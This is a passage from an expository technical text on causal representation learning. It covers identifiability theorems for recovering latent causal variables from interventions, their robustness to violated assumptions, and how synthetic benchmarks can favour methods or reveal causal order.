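The step fails if the other variables do not vary freely. If blue is always twice as bright as red in these pictures, 2R − B is always zero, so any multiple of it could be added to the estimate without changing its value. Ahuja and colleagues exclude this case by requiring the values of the other variables to fill a region of full dimension.

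The polynomial assumption is also essential. Suppose a do-intervention sets Z2 to zero, and let Z2′ = Z2(1 + Z1²). Z2′ is zero whenever Z2 is, so the intervention holds it constant too, even though it mixes the two variables. Assuming a polynomial decoder excludes Z2′, because recovering Z2 from it requires dividing by 1 + Z1². If the mixing can be any smooth invertible function, Z2′ is not excluded. A second do-intervention that sets Z2 to 1 would exclude it, because Z2′ would then vary with Z1, but other variables could match Z2 at both values and differ in between. Ahuja and colleagues prove that with enough do-interventions on the same variable, at different values, the variable can be recovered approximately, up to an invertible function.

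Interventions that leave the target random can also give information by changing the range of values the latent variables take. Suppose Z1 lies between 0 and 1, and Z2 is Z1 plus a random term between 0 and 1. The pairs (Z1, Z2) fill a slanted parallelogram. After a hard intervention on Z2 they fill a rectangle, and the only linear maps from one upright rectangle to another rescale the axes or swap them. With more variables the result is weaker, and each estimate may mix a few latent variables. Soft interventions also work if they make the target's range independent of its causes. But the range gives no information if the variables are Gaussian, because they can then take any value both before and after the intervention.

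### What cancels between two environments

Densities contain more information than ranges, but a distortion changes densities too. If z is the latent state behind a measurement x, the log-density of x equals the log-density of z plus a term that depends only on how the mixing function f stretches space around z. When f is the same in two environments, subtracting removes this term:

log p¹(x) − log p⁰(x) = log p¹(z) − log p⁰(z).

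We can estimate the left side from measurements alone. On the right, every mechanism that is the same in both environments also cancels, leaving only the mechanisms that the intervention changed. *Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) identifies this difference as the common object in several identifiability proofs, including those of Buchholz, von Kügelgen and Varıcı described below. Each proof then needs its own argument to show which latent variables are compatible with the differences.

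If the instrument also changes between environments, for example because somebody moves the camera, the stretching terms no longer cancel. *Towards Causal Representation Learning with Observable Sources as Auxiliaries* (2025) handles such a case by assuming that the mixing function preserves volume, which makes these terms zero in every environment. The paper describes this assumption as quite strict.

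### Gaussian latent variables behind any smooth instrument

In *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) restrict the latent variables to linear mechanisms with Gaussian noise, but let f be any smooth function that never gives two latent states the same measurement. One dataset is known to be undisturbed, and each of the others comes from an intervention on a single latent variable. Every latent variable is targeted at least once, but which intervention targets which variable is unknown.

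For Gaussian latent variables, the difference in log-densities is a quadratic function. In the lamp example, where Z2 = Z1 + e2 and both random terms have variance 1, raising the variance of Z1 to 4 gives

(3/8) z1² − ln 2.

So two pictures have the same log-density ratio exactly when their values of Z1 are equally far from zero, however the instrument has distorted the pictures. Any rival model must also have Gaussian latent variables, and if its first variable is the target, its ratio is also a constant plus a multiple of ẑ1². The two expressions must agree on every picture, so ẑ1² is proportional to z1², and by continuity ẑ1 is proportional to z1. The argument needs the Gaussian assumption because if the rival's noise could have any distribution, ẑ1 = z1³ would be just as acceptable.

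A hard intervention on Z2 that gives it variance 4 produces the ratio

½(z2 − z1)² − z2²/8 − ln 2,

whose two squares correspond to the rank-two change in the linear case. Starting from the variables without causes, Buchholz and colleagues use the shapes of these quadratic functions to prove that every model that fits the data has the true latent variables up to a linear map. They can then apply the results of Squires and colleagues, so hard and soft interventions identify as much as they do with linear measurements. The number of latent variables also follows from the data.

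Buchholz and colleagues defend the Gaussian assumption partly by arguing that the model can fit very complex data, such as images, if the mixing function is flexible enough. Because of this flexibility, a good fit to data from a single environment is not evidence that the latent variables are Gaussian.

They also give counterexamples for the main assumptions:

- Do-interventions are not enough to identify the latent variables even up to a linear map. They confine the data to a slice of the latent space, where the ratio above is undefined. Ahuja and colleagues can use them only because they restrict f.
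- If all interventions change only the noise of their targets, any causal graph is compatible with the data.
- The result is false if the noise can have an arbitrary distribution.
- With d latent variables, d − 2 interventions are too few even for recovery up to a linear map.

The proof suggests a way to learn the variables with a classifier. A neural network h maps each picture to estimates of the latent variables, and for each intervention the classifier learns to distinguish pictures taken under that intervention from undisturbed ones. With equal numbers of both, the log-odds of the best possible classifier equal the log-density ratio. Buchholz and colleagues therefore restrict the classifier's last layer to the form this ratio must take: a constant, linear and squared terms in the estimate of the intervened variable, and the square of a weighted sum of all the estimates. After training,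 the weights in that sum give the graph. Two penalties discourage cycles and unnecessary arrows.

Gamella and colleagues later tried this method, among others, on the light tunnel. The squares make its training problem non-convex. In practice, it often fails to find the best solution unless the interventions also shift the mean of their targets, although the theorem shows that the latent variables are identifiable without such shifts.

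### Two hard interventions on each variable

Von Kügelgen and colleagues place no restrictions on the mechanisms or the mixing function beyond smoothness and invertibility. But they require two different hard interventions on each variable, and the learner must know which two datasets come from interventions on the same variable. A laboratory could provide such pairs by running the same procedure at two settings, even without knowing what the procedure affects inside the system.

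If two environments both intervene on green, one with an average brightness of 0.4 and the other with 0.6, all the other mechanisms cancel in the ratio of their densities, so the ratio depends only on green. In a rival model, the same two environments must correspond to two hard interventions on some learned variable, say Ẑ3, so the ratio must also depend only on Ẑ3. Changing another learned variable while holding Ẑ3 fixed therefore leaves the ratio the same. If the ratio strictly rises or falls with green, green must stay the same too, so green is a function of Ẑ3 alone. Repeating this argument for every pair gives element-wise recovery without any undisturbed data.

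The graph then follows from the independence relations between the recovered variables, assuming faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only where the graph implies it. This assumption excludes coincidences such as two causal paths that cancel exactly.

The argument fails if the two interventions on a variable give it the same density over part of its range. The ratio is constant there, and if this happens to more than one variable, a nonlinear map can mix them inside that region without changing any of the observed distributions. The argument also fails for soft interventions, because the ratio then depends on the target's causes as well as on the target.

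Von Kügelgen and colleagues describe the intervention targets as unknown, but when each intervention has a single target, a learner that knows which environments share a target would gain nothing from a list of the targets. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two kinds of knowledge are equivalent up to the numbering of the variables, which is arbitrary.

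With only two latent variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues need one hard intervention on each, plus undisturbed data. Suppose Z1 causes Z2. Comparing the intervention on Z1 with the undisturbed data shows, as before, that Z1 depends on a single learned variable, Ẑ1. Under the hard intervention on Z2, Z2 and Ẑ2 are independent of their causes. So for each value of Ẑ1, the map from Ẑ2 to Z2 has to turn one fixed distribution into another fixed distribution. Only one increasing function and one decreasing function can do this, so the map cannot change with Ẑ1. The proof would not work with a soft intervention, because the distributions could then change with Ẑ1.

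This reasoning assumes that the learner has matched the environments to the right variables. In a rival solution, the experiment on Z2 could be matched to Ẑ1 and the experiment on Z1 to Ẑ2. To exclude this, von Kügelgen and colleagues add a condition that the mechanisms are not "fine-tuned" to one another. The condition concerns the ratio of Z2's density under its own intervention to its density given Z1 in the undisturbed system. Some continuous function of this ratio must have a different average in the undisturbed data than under the intervention on Z1. In the lamp example, with interventions that set each variance to 4, the logarithm of the ratio averages about −0.44 in the undisturbed data and −0.82 under the intervention on Z1, so the condition holds. It would fail only through a coincidence between mechanisms that should be unrelated.

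Even a perfect element-wise recovery leaves the scale of each variable arbitrary, so we can't use the recovered variables to predict the exact outcome of an intervention in physical units. Rescaling the variables doesn't change the strength of an arrow, if we measure strength by how much the joint distribution changes when we cut the arrow and give the effect an independent copy of its cause as input. For the two lamps, this strength is half a bit.

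### Counting nonzero entries in score differences

Varıcı and colleagues prove recovery in the same general setting by a different argument, which comes with an algorithm. The argument extends their work on linear measurements and again uses the score, the gradient of the log-density.

Suppose two hard interventions give Z1 a normal distribution with mean zero, one with variance 1 and the other with variance 4. The first coordinate of the score contains −z1 from the mechanism of Z1 in one environment, and −z1/4 in the other. All other mechanisms are the same and cancel, including those of any variables that Z1 affects. The score difference is therefore

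(−0.75 z1, 0).

Now describe the same system with axes rotated by 45 degrees, so that the coordinates are (z1 + z2)/√2 and (z2 − z1)/√2. The difference becomes approximately

(−0.53 z1, 0.53 z1),

and both entries are nonzero. At the point z1 = 2, z2 = 1, for example, the difference is (−1.5, 0) on the true axes and about (−1.06, 1.06) on the rotated ones.

We can do the same with a pair of interventions on Z2 that also have variances 1 and 4. The table gives the average size of each entry over the undisturbed lamp data, where Z1 has variance 1 and Z2 has variance 2.

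| Coordinates | Pair on Z1 | Pair on Z2 |
|---|---|---|
| True | (0.60, 0) | (0, 0.85) |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | (0.42, 0.42) | (0.60, 0.60) |

The true coordinates give two nonzero entries and the rotated ones give four. Varıcı and colleagues prove that with n latent variables no encoder can give fewer than n nonzero entries. When the learner knows the pairs, every encoder that reaches this minimum, with one entry for each pair, recovers the latent variables element-wise. Their algorithm has four steps:

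1. Estimate the scores of the measurements in every environment and take the differences.
2. For a candidate encoder, convert these differences to the learned coordinates by multiplying them by the transposed matrix of derivatives of the decoder.
3. Search for the encoder that leaves the fewest nonzero entries, with one for each pair of environments.
4. Compare each intervention with the undisturbed data to find the arrows.

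The last step works because a hard intervention changes the score in the coordinates of its target and of the target's direct causes. If we intervene to make Z2 independent of Z1 with variance 4, the score before the intervention minus the score after it is (z2 − z1, z1 − ¾z2). The first entry is nonzero, so there is an arrow from Z1 to Z2. When we intervene on Z1 instead, the second entry of the difference is zero, so there is no arrow from Z2 to Z1. This step requires an intervention to change the score in the coordinate of each direct cause of its target. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (2024) shows that this holds for hard interventions, and also for models with additive noise whose density is analytic.

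The learner does not have to know which environments form a pair. Varıcı and colleagues prove that, with undisturbed data, only the correct pairing allows a solution that satisfies all the constraints. The algorithm can therefore try every pairing until it finds a solution. With eight latent variables, there are 40,320 possible pairings. Undisturbed data also make the faithfulness assumption unnecessary.

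The counting argument fails for soft interventions. Suppose one intervention weakens the arrow from Z1 to Z2 so that Z2 = ½Z1 + e2, and another weakens it so that Z2 = ¼Z1 + e2. Both entries of the score difference are then nonzero even in the true coordinates, so we can no longer identify the true axes as the ones with a single nonzero entry for each pair of interventions.

The other weak point is estimating the score. In simulations by Varıcı and colleagues with five latent variables and an average of five true arrows, the average SHD was at most 0.12 when the algorithm was given exact scores. When it had to estimate them from samples of only 100, the average rose to between 4.4 and 5.1, about what it would be if the algorithm drew no arrows. None of the four nonlinear identification theorems gives a sufficient sample size, and Lee and colleagues note that estimation is less well understood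 than identifiability in this field.

### Six conditions

Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, sort the usual assumptions about data into six conditions:

1. Single targets: each intervention changes the mechanism of exactly one latent variable.
2. Hard interventions, not soft ones.
3. Pairing: where a theorem uses two interventions on each variable, the environments come in matched pairs.
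4. Sufficient difference: the ratio of a variable's two new densities has a nonzero slope almost everywhere.
5. Independent samples: the measurements within an environment are independent draws from one distribution.
6. Known latent dimension: the learner knows the number of latent variables.

All the theorems above assume that the distribution in each environment is known. In practice, it usually has to be estimated from independent samples. The table compares the theorems on the other five conditions.

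| Theorem | Single targets | Hard interventions | Known pairs | Sufficient difference | Known dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and colleagues, polynomial mixing | yes | yes, do-interventions | no | no | yes |
| Buchholz and colleagues, Gaussian latent variables | yes | yes, but not do-interventions | no | no, any real change | no |
| Von Kügelgen and colleagues, two variables | yes | yes | no | yes, from the undisturbed mechanism | yes |
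| Von Kügelgen and colleagues, any number | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Varıcı and colleagues, unknown pairs | yes | yes | no, but two interventions per variable | yes | yes |

The first two theorems don't require pairs of interventions because they restrict the mixing function or the latent distribution. The last two allow any smooth invertible mixing function and any smooth mechanisms, but require twice as many interventions.

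Knowing the latent dimension is a mild requirement when there is no measurement noise, because the measurements then lie on a surface whose dimension equals the number of latent variables. Independent samples are harder to obtain from video, where each frame resembles the one before. Acartürk and colleagues point out that each condition may be reasonable in some setting, but real systems seldom satisfy all of them together.

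### Many changes at once

Ng and colleagues drop the first three conditions together. Their environments may contain soft interventions on several unknown variables at once, with no known pairs, and the mixing can be any sufficiently smooth invertible function. They assume instead that each latent variable equals a function of its causes plus Gaussian noise, or follows a similar model in which the amount of noise varies.

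We can find the direction of the arrows from third derivatives of the log-density. Suppose Z2 = Z1² + e2, with noise of variance 1. The second derivative of the log-density with respect to z2 is −1 everywhere, so the third derivative is zero. With respect to z1, the second derivative is −1 + 2z2 − 6z1², which varies from point to point. A variable that affects nothing else always has a constant second derivative in such a model, so we can find it, remove it and repeat with the remaining variables.

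This recovers the whole graph. The estimate of each latent variable may still contain an unknown amount of any direct cause that also directly causes everything the variable affects. In a chain Z1 → Z2 → Z3, Z2 is recovered separately because Z1 does not affect Z3 directly, but the estimate of Z3 may contain some of Z2 because Z3 affects no other variable.

In return, the environments must differ enough that the first, second and third derivatives of the log-density change across them in linearly independent ways. For two variables joined by an arrow, there are seven such derivatives to consider, so the theorem needs eight environments, compared with four for two known pairs of hard interventions. If the mechanisms are linear, all third derivatives are zero and the condition cannot hold, which fits the earlier result that soft interventions do not identify the graph of a linear model.

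### Recovering a block

Acartürk and colleagues also replace the first four conditions, but aim for less. Their goal is to separate the variables that the interventions reached from all the others, without separating the members of either group. They call the set of all variables that at least one environment targets the active block. Interventions may be soft, may have several unknown targets and need no pairs. There are two requirements:

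- Ancestral closure: every direct cause of a variable in the active block is also in the block.
- Rank: at almost every latent state, the score differences between the interventional environments and the undisturbed one span as many dimensions as the block has variables.

The theorem assumes an encoder and decoder that reproduce the measurements perfectly. It states that if the score differences in the learned coordinates are nonzero in only as many coordinates as the block has variables, those coordinates are an invertible function of the true block alone. The reason is similar to that for a single variable. The true score differences span all the directions of the block, so if the learned ones are confined to those coordinates, the coordinates cannot change when only variables outside the block change.

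Suppose two environments each disturb both lamps and leave the rest of the scene unchanged. The first multiplies the variances of e1 and e2 by 4. The second multiplies the variance of e1 by 4 and that of e2 by 9. The two score differences point in different directions at almost every state, so the rank condition holds, and the learner can separate the pair of lamps from the rest of the scene. If the second environment had multiplied both variances by 9, its score difference would have been a multiple of the first, and the rank would have been one, which is too low for a block of two.

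Ancestral closure rules out a more misleading failure. Suppose Z1 causes Z2 and the only experiment changes the variance of e2. The active block then contains Z2 but not its cause Z1, which violates ancestral closure. The score difference has two nonzero entries in the true coordinates but only one in the coordinates Z1 and Z2 − Z1. A learner that looks for a single affected coordinate would therefore return the random term e2 = Z2 − Z1 instead of Z2.

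Earlier block results used other kinds of information, such as a known causal graph with known targets, or blocks that stay unchanged across environments. This theorem instead identifies the block that changes, so it is most useful when the interventions reach only part of a system. If they reach every latent variable, the block is the whole latent state, and any invertible encoder with the right number of outputs satisfies the theorem. The theorem requires independent samples and a known latent dimension, and the robot experiments in the same paper deliberately violate both requirements.

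### When the assumptions hold only approximately

Assumptions such as a polynomial measurement function or a Gaussian distribution never hold exactly in real experiments. Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024), in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, show that some identifiability theorems become useless in practice when an assumption is even slightly wrong.

If we assume polynomial mixing, for example, the theorem excludes any wrong representation that fits the data perfectly but requires a continuous mixing function that is not polynomial. But on a bounded region, polynomials can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like, including the excluded one. We may need an enormous amount of data to tell the true polynomial from one of these approximations. The same problem affects piecewise linear functions, which many neural networks compute.

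Buchholz and Schölkopf demonstrated this with two Gaussian latent variables. Their mixing function approximately rotated each point around the centre by an angle that depended on its distance from the centre. Such a twist leaves the Gaussian distribution unchanged. They built the twist from linear pieces, so an existing theorem guaranteed that the latent variables could be recovered up to a linear map. They then trained a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns an encoder and a decoder together, starting from the correct solution. Training moved it away from that solution, to a simple rotation or reflection of the data. Keeping the true twist improved the fit too little to outweigh the network's bias towards simple functions.

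This experiment had no interventions, which could have supplied a stronger signal. But Ahuja and colleagues' proof for do-interventions relies on the polynomial step before it uses any intervention. They do extend that step to functions that are close to polynomial, and obtain approximately affine recovery.

For a different class of mixing functions, Buchholz and Schölkopf prove that small violations do only small damage. A local isometry is a map that preserves distances between nearby points, as when we roll up a sheet of paper without stretching it. They measure how far a mixing function f departs from this ideal by a number Θ, which averages the local stretching of f and of its inverse. If the latent variables are independent and not Gaussian, there is a way to estimate them such that

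MCC ≥ 1 − CΘ²,

when Θ is small enough. The constant C does not depend on f. Halving Θ reduces the guaranteed shortfall by a factor of four, so a bound of 0.96 would become 0.99.

The estimate comes from two steps. The first is to choose, among all representations that fit the data, the one closest to a local isometry. A theorem from the mathematics of elastic materials shows that a map that is close to some rotation at every point must be close to a single rotation overall, so the chosen representation is a linear map of the true one plus a small nonlinear remainder. The second step is to apply linear ICA. Buchholz and Schölkopf prove that the remainder then causes an error in the MCC that again shrinks with the square of the remainder.

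The full result requires independent latent variables, so it does not cover causal graphs with arrows. The bound assumes unlimited data and leaves C unspecified, and the optimisation in the first step is hard to carry out. The first step does not require independence, and Buchholz and Schölkopf suggest combining it with causal methods for linear measurements. A complete guarantee for this combination would also have to show that those methods tolerate the remaining nonlinearity, but rank tests may be sensitive to it.

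Some real instruments are also far from isometric. In the light tunnel, the dimming depends on the difference between the filter angles, so rescaling each angle separately cannot bring the map close to an isometry.

All four identification arguments assume X = f(Z) exactly, with no measurement noise. Buchholz and colleagues note that their theorem extends to X = f(Z) + noise if the noise is independent of the latent variables. One first removes the effect of the noise from the distribution of the measurements, a standard operation called deconvolution, and then applies the theorem. Yi and colleagues give a more general condition. The noise must act through the same random process in every model, and two different noise-free distributions must never become identical after the noise acts on them. Normal noise of known variance is an example. With these extensions, one can recover the mixing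 function and the distribution of the latent variables, but a single noisy picture may still be compatible with a range of latent values.

Noise that depends on the latent variables is harder to handle. In a camera, for example, the random variation in a pixel grows with the amount of light that reaches it. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure*, study such noise when it leaves the measurements dependent on one another even with the latent variables fixed. They treat the extra dependence as a disturbance of a standard factor model, in which a few hidden factors account for the correlations among many measurements. They prove that the subspace belonging to the latent variables can be recovered exactly if the disturbance is limited and the model's spectrum is sufficiently well separated. Recovering each variable separately requires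 a further sparsity assumption. They also prove that the subspace can be recovered approximately when the conditions for exact recovery are not guaranteed. These guarantees do not cover the arrows between the latent variables.

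## Tests on data generated to fit the theorem

A proof about unlimited data leaves open whether a program can find the latent variables in a finite sample, and researchers usually check this on data that they generate themselves. Every accuracy figure in the last two sections came from such a test. The main experiment of Buchholz and colleagues, whose theorem allows any smooth invertible mixing function but assumes linear mechanisms with Gaussian noise, follows the usual steps:

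1. Draw a causal graph. Each pair of latent variables gets an arrow with the same probability, chosen so that a graph with d variables has 2d arrows on average. The arrows follow a random ordering of the variables, which rules out cycles.
2. Draw the mechanisms. Each arrow has a random sign and a strength between 0.25 and 1, and the variance of each variable's noise is between 1 and 2.
3. Sample the latent variables 10,000 times without any intervention.
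4. Intervene on each variable in turn. The intervention removes the arrows into the variable, draws a new noise variance from the same range and shifts the mean by an amount between 1 and 2. Each intervention gives another 10,000 samples.
5. Mix the latent variables. A neural network with random weights and three hidden layers turns each list of 5 or 10 latent values into 20 or 100 measurements. All environments share the same network.
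6. Train the encoder on the measurements, with a label for the environment that each one came from.
7. Compare the estimates with the true latent values and the true graph, which the encoder never saw.

The random network has to be invertible so that its output determines the latent values. Buchholz and colleagues use an activation function that shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero, which makes it invertible. Random weight matrices also preserve all the information, with probability one, as long as no layer is narrower than the one before it.

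The procedure generates 60,000 samples in total with five latent variables and 110,000 with ten. The table compares the method with a standard variational autoencoder and the linear method of Squires and colleagues. The last column gives the score of a graph with no arrows.

| Latent variables | Measurements | MCC | MCC, autoencoder | MCC, linear method | SHD | SHD, no arrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
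| 5 | 20 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 1.8 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 3.6 | 18.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 1.6 | 18.6 |

The method recovered the latent variables almost perfectly in all four settings and did better with 100 measurements than with 20. The linear method did badly, which Buchholz and colleagues expected because the mixing was far from linear.

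The graph scores are harder to interpret. Five variables form only ten pairs, and the generator aims for ten arrows, so every five-variable graph has an arrow between every pair. These graphs test whether the method finds the order of the variables, but not whether it leaves out arrows that don't exist. The ten-variable graphs can test this, because only about 20 of their 45 pairs have an arrow. Buchholz and colleagues also choose how many estimated arrows to keep by matching the generator's average, which a laboratory would not have.

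### Which papers used which data

According to Gamella and colleagues, researchers "by and large" test new CRL methods on synthetic data that follow the methods' own assumptions. They cite 16 papers as examples and name three others that use real datasets to illustrate possible applications. One of the three is a 2023 paper by Zhang and colleagues, who prove identifiability from soft interventions when the mixing function is a polynomial. The table shows how well Gamella and colleagues' claim fits the main papers on interventions.

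| Paper | Mixing functions covered by the theorem | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | linear | simulations with 5 latent variables and 10 measurements; gene-expression measurements, and simulations from a model fitted to them |
| Ahuja and colleagues | polynomial | random polynomials of degree 2 or 3, with 6 or 10 latent variables and 200 measurements; rendered images of two balls |
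| Buchholz and colleagues | any smooth invertible function | random linear maps and random neural networks; rendered images of 2, 5 or 10 balls |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | any smooth invertible function | random neural networks with 2 latent variables and 2 measurements; a further simulation with 3 latent variables |
| Zhang and colleagues | polynomial | a real dataset, as an illustration |
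| Varıcı and colleagues | any smooth invertible function | simulations with 5 or 8 latent variables and up to 100 measurements |
| Gamella and colleagues | no new theorem | pictures and sensor readings from the light tunnel, and a simulator of the tunnel |
| Lee and colleagues | linear | none |

Of the six papers from 2022 to 2024, four contain no measurements of a real system. Ahuja, Buchholz and their colleagues also used a rendering program that was not written to suit their theorems, so it would be too strong to say that most methods have been tested only on data drawn from their own model. Squires and colleagues are among the 16 examples even though they analysed real cells. Nobody knows the true latent values in those cells, so only the simulated tests in the six papers could show whether a method had found the right variables.

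Researchers who study causal discovery, where the causal variables are measured and only the graph is unknown, use real data more often. In *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data*, Brouillard, Squires and colleagues (2025) reviewed 167 papers from major machine-learning conferences between 2019 and 2024. They found that 20% used only purely synthetic data, while 62% used at least one real dataset. But the real datasets had little variety. About a third of the papers with real data used the same set of protein measurements from 2005, and 80% of the real datasets had 20 variables or fewer.

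### Why researchers simulate

The most basic reason is that the true values of latent variables are not recorded. A program that labels photographs can be scored against labels written by people, but no such labels exist for the internal state of a cell. Causal questions are hard to check even when researchers measure every variable. In *Position*, Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025) give the example of a vaccine, where one can observe what happens to a person with it or without it, but never both. In CRL the variables themselves are also unmeasured, so the MCC can be computed only if somebody knows the causes from another source, as the builders of the light tunnel do.

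Simulation also lets researchers meet a theorem's conditions exactly. The theorems for general mixing functions require the ratio of a variable's densities under two interventions to have a nonzero slope. Varıcı and colleagues allow exceptions at isolated points, so in their test they can give both interventions a mean of zero and change only the variance, which makes the ratio flat only at zero. Von Kügelgen and colleagues require a nonzero slope everywhere. Two normal densities with different means and the same variance meet that condition. Researchers can switch between these cases in a simulation by changing one line of code, but in a laboratory they can't observe either density because the variable is hidden.

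Most of the theorems require at least one intervention on every latent variable. This is easy to arrange in a simulation, where the variables are known. In a real experiment they are unknown, and researchers can intervene only on what their equipment can reach. The usual synthetic test also makes it easy to infer how many latent variables there are. Buchholz and colleagues, for example, intervene on each variable exactly once, so the number of environments determines the number of variables.

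Poinsot and colleagues point out that controlled experiments are expensive, slow and sometimes unethical, and that even a good trial loses participants in ways that are not random. A simulation can also produce a hundred different causal systems overnight, far more than the one a laboratory usually has. Brouillard and colleagues think researchers exaggerate the difficulty of using real data. They call it a misconception that real datasets are scarce or impossible to evaluate quantitatively, and recommend testing whether a model can predict the outcome of an intervention left out of training, which doesn't require knowing the true causal graph. Yet 89% of the causal discovery studies that used real data with interventions did not score their models this way.

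The last reason is that a new proof is enough to publish, so researchers are under little pressure to spend a year collecting data that might not satisfy its assumptions. Von Kügelgen and colleagues describe their main contributions as theoretical, so their experiment is small. They simulated 50 systems with two latent variables and fitted each with one model that had the correct graph and intervention targets and others that had a wrong graph or mismatched targets. In most cases the correct model fitted new data best, and it was the only one that recovered the latent variables reliably. That is a reasonable illustration of a theorem about two variables. Lee and colleagues, whose contribution is a set of error bounds, include no experiment.

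### What the tests are good for

Poinsot and colleagues argue that synthetic experiments are necessary, though not sufficient. They write about causal machine learning in general, and mostly about estimating treatment effects, but their reasons apply at least as well to CRL. With synthetic data, the researcher knows the right answer and can change one condition while holding the others fixed. Poinsot and colleagues recommend starting with a small graph, simple mechanisms, plenty of data and no violated assumptions, then adding one complication at a time.

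Ahuja and colleagues used this control to test their theoretical claim that a method can recover the latent variables without interventions if the range of each variable does not depend on the others. When they trained the method on data generated from independent, uniformly distributed latent variables, which satisfy this condition, its MCC was between 0.91 and 0.99. They then kept the same polynomial mixing but drew the latent variables from causal models with arrows, which do not satisfy the condition, and the MCC fell to between 0.59 and 0.73. For the same causal models, a method that used one do-intervention on each variable reached 0.95 or more. It would be very hard to find three real datasets that differed only in these respects.

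Ahuja and colleagues tested one setting that the theorem doesn't cover. With ten latent variables and polynomials of degree three, the proof requires at least 286 measurements, but they used 200. The method with do-interventions still scored 0.97 or more. The requirement therefore seems stricter than necessary, at least for polynomials with random coefficients.

A simulation can also separate sources of error that always occur together in practice. The method of Varıcı and colleagues needs the gradient of the log-density, which they could calculate exactly in a simulation because the model was known. With eight latent variables and about 14 arrows, the average SHD was about 1.5 with exact gradients and between 10.5 and 11.9 with gradients estimated from 300 samples. So the search for the encoder worked fairly well, and most of the errors came from estimating the gradients.

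Synthetic tests are also useful for checking code. Gamella and colleagues ran existing methods on synthetic data like those in the original papers before trying them on the light tunnel, to rule out a bug in their own pipeline as the cause of any later failure. Simulations are less reliable for checking a proof. If a method fails even though every assumption holds, the theorem may be false, but the sample may also be too small or the training may have stopped at a poor solution. If the method succeeds, the test shows only that it works on the systems the researchers happened to sample.

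### How the choice of data can favour a method

The main objection is that the people who design the test usually want their own method to do well. Poinsot and colleagues accept this. They cite Curth and colleagues (2021), who found that the ranking of methods changed substantially when they changed only how a well-known benchmark generated its outcomes. Brouillard and colleagues add that many synthetic datasets in causal discovery come from the same kind of model that the method then fits, and they believe that results on such data overestimate how well the methods work.

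There are clear cases of this in CRL. The theorem of Varıcı and colleagues covers any smooth invertible mixing function, but in their experiment the measurements are

X = tanh(GZ),

and the encoder has the form

Ẑ = H arctanh(X).

The encoder can therefore undo the nonlinearity from the start, and training only has to find the matrix H. The experiment also gives the learner the environment pairs, although the paper's main advance is a proof that this information is unnecessary. The results support the algorithm in this easier case but are not evidence that it can invert an unknown nonlinear instrument.

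The shift in step 4 of the protocol is another example. The theorem does not require it, but the training procedure of Buchholz and colleagues often fails without it, so their main experiments include one. To compare their method with that of Squires and colleagues, they also copied the earlier paper's test, in which the mixing is linear and the interventions change only the variance. On this test, the version of their method with a neural network had an MCC of 0.05, even with 50,000 samples from each environment. A version with a linear encoder had 0.90, and the method of Squires and colleagues had 0.83. Buchholz and colleagues report all of this, but a reader who saw only the results for nonlinear mixing would think that their method was close to perfect.

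Even a neutral designer can only simulate what they know about. Poinsot and colleagues call the rest "unknown unknowns" and treat them as a limit of synthetic data that rigour cannot remove. One response is to fit a model to real measurements and generate data from it, as Squires and colleagues did with gene expression. This can make the effect strengths more realistic, but the generated data still satisfy the model's assumptions.

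Fitted models also introduce errors. Poinsot and colleagues examined RealCause, a popular program that learns from a real dataset and produces new data with a known treatment effect. On one benchmark, they reproduced its published error of 0.17, where the true average effect was 4.02. Changing only the random seed gave an average error of 0.38 over 20 seeds, with a maximum of 1.77. Keeping the seed fixed and using 100 versions of the dataset gave an average of 0.95 and a maximum of 9.45. The apparent ranking of the methods under test also changed, so a benchmark based on one seed could rank the wrong method first.

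The two sides agree on more than one would guess from their titles. Poinsot and colleagues want real experiments alongside synthetic ones, Gamella and colleagues call the more elaborate synthetic benchmarks extremely valuable, and Brouillard and colleagues see a use for synthetic data that deliberately violate a method's assumptions. They differ mainly about what to do first. Poinsot and colleagues want researchers to understand a method on fully controlled data before trusting more realistic data. Brouillard and colleagues think starting from methods has left the field too far from real problems, and would start from applications.

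CRL most obviously lacks tests that break an assumption on purpose. The results of such tests are hard to guess, as Poinsot and colleagues found with CausalNF, a method that predicts what would have happened to the same case under different conditions. CausalNF assumes that the mechanisms are smooth and invertible. When they broke this assumption by passing the noise through a sine wave or a function made of straight segments, the errors hardly changed. They then trained CausalNF on data from two causal models that produce identical observations but imply different answers. It learned the same model every time, so its answers were badly wrong whenever the other model was true.

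A few CRL papers include something similar. Von Kügelgen and colleagues tried three latent variables with only one intervention on each, though their theorem requires two. Given the order of the variables, they could usually still pick the right intervention targets and recover the variables approximately. But most published tests satisfy the theorem's conditions. The method of Buchholz and colleagues later failed on real pictures from the light tunnel, and Gamella and colleagues suspect that measurement noise caused the failure. Adding noise after step 5 would have been an easy way to look for this weakness years earlier.

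### When the simulation reveals the causal order

Simulated data can also contain clues that nobody meant to include. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, found one in the standard benchmarks for causal discovery. If A causes B with strength w, then

variance of B = w² × variance of A + variance of B's own noise.

An effect's variance comes from its causes and its own noise, so variance tends to grow from cause to effect. Benchmarks at the time commonly used causal strengths drawn between 0.5 and 2, with random signs, and noise standard deviations drawn from the same range. With these settings, if A causes B, A has no causes and no other path connects them, B has the larger variance with a probability above 0.93.

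Reisach and colleagues measured the pattern by varsortability, the share of directed paths that lead from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one. It averaged more than 0.94 in their simulated linear systems. To exploit the pattern, they wrote a deliberately simple method that sorts the variables by variance, regresses each on the ones before it, and keeps the predictors that matter. On graphs with up to 50 variables, this method did as well as NOTEARS and GOLEM, two prominent algorithms that search for the whole graph by continuous optimisation.

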